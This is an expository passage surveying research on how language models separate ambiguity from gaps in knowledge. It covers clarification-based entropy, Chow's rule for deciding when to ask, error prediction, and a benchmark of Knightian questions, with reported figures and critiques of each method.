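One way to separate the sources of doubt is to clarify the question and see whether the uncertainty goes away. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) used this to test a simpler method, which looks for clues in how a model's answers disagree. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over then. Both answers are factually right but depend on different readings of "in 1920".

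Nan and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model used the ten answers to attribute the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. To check these labels, they generated a clarified version of each question and measured the entropy again. The table shows how much the entropy fell for questions from AmbigQA.

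| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 37.1% | 42.1% |
| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| Gap in knowledge | 24.3% | 30.2% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are modest. Some of each fall may be due to chance, because the researchers selected questions on which ten answers happened to disagree, and a second set of ten would tend to disagree less anyway. Clarifying a question can also add facts that help a model answer it. The test therefore supports the labels on average but cannot show whether a particular question's label is correct, as Nan and colleagues acknowledge.

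An earlier method generates several possible clarifications of a question, has the model answer the question under each one, and compares the answers. It uses the same entropy formula as an ensemble of networks, but with clarifications in place of the networks. The part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between the answers is therefore aleatoric, whereas in an ensemble it is epistemic.

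Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the model's answers are unnecessary for detecting ambiguity and can mislead. Suppose a user asks when the television series *The Office* ended, which could mean the British or the American version. If the model knows both dates, it gives two answers, but the two clarifications had already shown that the question was ambiguous. If it knows only the American date and gives that for both versions, the question looks unambiguous. A clear question can also look ambiguous if two wordings with the same meaning get different answers.

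They therefore generate clarifications of the question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups, without generating any answers. Some versions also estimate how likely each meaning is. For example, someone who asks whose face is on the ten-dollar bill probably means the American bill rather than the Canadian or Australian one.

Chow's rule, applied to meanings instead of labels, uses this likelihood to decide whether to ask. Suppose the model can answer correctly under every meaning, misreading the question has a loss of 1, and asking for clarification has a loss of 0.1. If the user means the American bill with 95% probability, answering has an expected loss of 0.05, so the model should answer. If the probability is 60%, the expected loss is 0.4, so it should ask.

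In tests on three collections, which covered text questions, questions about pictures and database queries, the best version of the method ranked an ambiguous input above a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. Both scores are closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to what a reliable detector would achieve. The new method produced between 4 and 26 times fewer tokens, so it needs much less computation.

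Comparing the answers under each interpretation can also help a system decide whether to ask for clarification. Nahum and colleagues point out that "the tallest building in the world" may be the same building whether the user means the highest occupied floor or the highest tip. They count this as ambiguity because the difference could matter later in the conversation. But when the immediate reply is the same either way, asking which measure the user meant would waste the user's time. To recognise such cases, a system has to answer the question under each interpretation, and the comparison is reliable only if the system knows the answers.

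A model could also guess what the user meant and average its answers over several guesses. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested this with five guessed clarifications per question. Omissions and ambiguity reduced accuracy, and the guesses restored it "only somewhat". This is unsurprising, because guessing adds no information about what the user wants.

### Using ambiguity to predict errors

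Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimated how likely a question is to be ambiguous and used that estimate to predict whether the model's answer would be wrong. They did not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty completely.

They found that high uncertainty is a good sign of error on clear questions but a weak one on ambiguous questions, where the error rate is similar at all levels of uncertainty. They therefore trained two error predictors, one for each kind of question. If *a* is the estimated probability that a question is ambiguous, the combined prediction is

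(1 − *a*) × prediction for clear questions + *a* × prediction for ambiguous questions

A second method adds a penalty for ambiguity to the error score, then rejects the answers with the worst totals. Across five language models and three sets of questions, information about ambiguity improved error prediction, by more than 0.10 on the PRR scale for some uncertainty scores. Some versions used the ambiguity labels that came with the questions, which a chatbot would not have.

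Estimating ambiguity is the difficult part. For the smaller Llama model, each of six uncertainty scores ranked an ambiguous AmbigQA question above a clear one only 54% or 55% of the time. Features taken from inside the model did so 71% to 73% of the time. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, neither approach exceeded 57%.

The study shows that the reason for doubt can matter even if a system can only answer or abstain. Chow's rule depends on the chance of error, and the same uncertainty score can imply different chances of error for clear and ambiguous questions.

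### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Image researchers can compare a new picture with the training pictures. A similar comparison is harder to interpret for a language model trained on much of the internet. Almost all long questions are worded differently from anything in the training text, yet models answer many of them correctly. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training text, so they can only guess what is missing from it.

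A question can be about something entirely new and still be easy. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Alex Bogdan describes a question about an invented school of mathematics. Four leading models gave the same answer every time, because they could work it out without having read about the school. Models can also fail on familiar material. Mistral 7B, a small model, calculated 47 × 83 correctly in only one of 15 attempts, although its training text presumably contained a great deal of multiplication.

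It therefore seems more useful to ask what a model lacks. It may lack a fact, for example about an event that happened after its training text was collected, or it may have all the facts and still reason badly. Looking something up helps much more with the first problem than the second.

Nan and colleagues tested this on difficult physics and chemistry questions. Their second model named the concept that the answers seemed to get wrong, and a web search supplied a short explanation of it. On physics questions that GPT-4o had been uncertain about, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. Llama 3 8B improved only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The researchers also checked 40 questions by hand, and 23 answers were still wrong after the search, usually because of faulty logic or mistakes in long calculations.

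In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the model's, as in the example with answers X and Y. Their definition doesn't mention distance from the training data. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, they replace them with those of an ideal version of the model, which has the same weights but a perfect prompt.

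This definition suits their application, in which a user supplies a document and asks about it. The document contains the necessary facts, and the main question is whether the model uses them well. They estimate the gap from three features inside the model: how far it relies on the document, how well it understands the document, and whether it is honest. This improved the PRR by up to 13 points over other methods. The definition is less convincing for questions without a document. The same prompt is used for every question, and it could hardly contain every fact the model lacks. If the ideal version of the model does not know the answer either, there may be no gap to measure.

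### A set of Knightian questions

Bogdan also tried to write questions that involve Knightian uncertainty. The questions include forecasts of unprecedented events, puzzles about invented things, moral dilemmas, and decisions that depend on opponents whose type is unknown. Each question had to meet three criteria: experts could not defend any base rate for it, leading models did not agree on a substantive answer, and its subject was rare or absent in training text.

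To check the last criterion, Bogdan searched the web for the invented names in 19 questions. Fifteen had no relevant results, and the other four had only a few, which Bogdan judged harmless. This is reasonable evidence that the names are new, but the question about the invented school of mathematics shows that a new name does not make a question unanswerable.

Bogdan had difficulty finding questions on which the models disagreed enough. Bogdan put each question to four models five times and rejected it if at least 80% of the replies gave the same substantive answer. One forecasting question, about a race between medical technologies, failed because 82% of replies chose the same option. Its replacement, about which type of asset would be the first to lose half its value, also failed because 94% chose commercial property. Bogdan finally used a question about which powers would sign the first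 binding treaty on AI safety, where the most common answer got 64%.

The models may have agreed because they had read the same news stories, as Bogdan suggests, so their agreement does not show that a probability is measurable. Disagreement does not show that a probability cannot be measured either, since models also disagree about difficult sums.

Scoring the answers is also hard, because a question without a known answer has no answer key. Bogdan therefore offered "cannot be determined" as an option and counted it as correct. The main experiment used the 31 questions that a computer could score this way, 20 of which were forecasts, plus 14 control questions on arithmetic and probability. Seven models answered each question five times under each of five instructions, which gave 7,875 responses.

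The models chose "cannot be determined" on 77.1% of the Knightian questions when told to answer directly, and on 62.1% to 66.5% when told to reason step by step, depending on how much reasoning they were asked to do. Accuracy on the control questions changed by less than two percentage points. The decline on the Knightian questions was clear in three Qwen models and uncertain in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, while the smallest model improved. None of the seven models was built to reason at length, so the result may not hold for newer models that are.

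The 77.1% partly reflects how Bogdan chose the questions. Bogdan removed questions on which the screening models agreed on a substantive answer but kept those on which they agreed that nobody could tell. Two of the four screening models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, also took part in the experiment.

"Cannot be determined" is also probably not always the best answer. One of Bogdan's sample puzzles defines a "fnobel" as a sequence in which each term is at most (1 + 1/*k*) times the one before, where *k* is the position of the earlier term. The question is whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on is a fnobel "of order 1". The puzzle does not define "order", but the sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" is a sensible reply. In a trial run, Bogdan nevertheless treated "cannot be determined" as the insight that short answers had missed.

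The forecasts raise a similar doubt. One sample question asks whether physicists will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035. Bogdan planned to take about half of the forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment, where people regularly give probabilities for such events. Knight would have called these estimates rather than measured probabilities, but he did not think people should refuse to make them. A model that considers a fifth force very unlikely and answers "no" gets no credit under Bogdan's scoring, even if that answer turns out to be correct.
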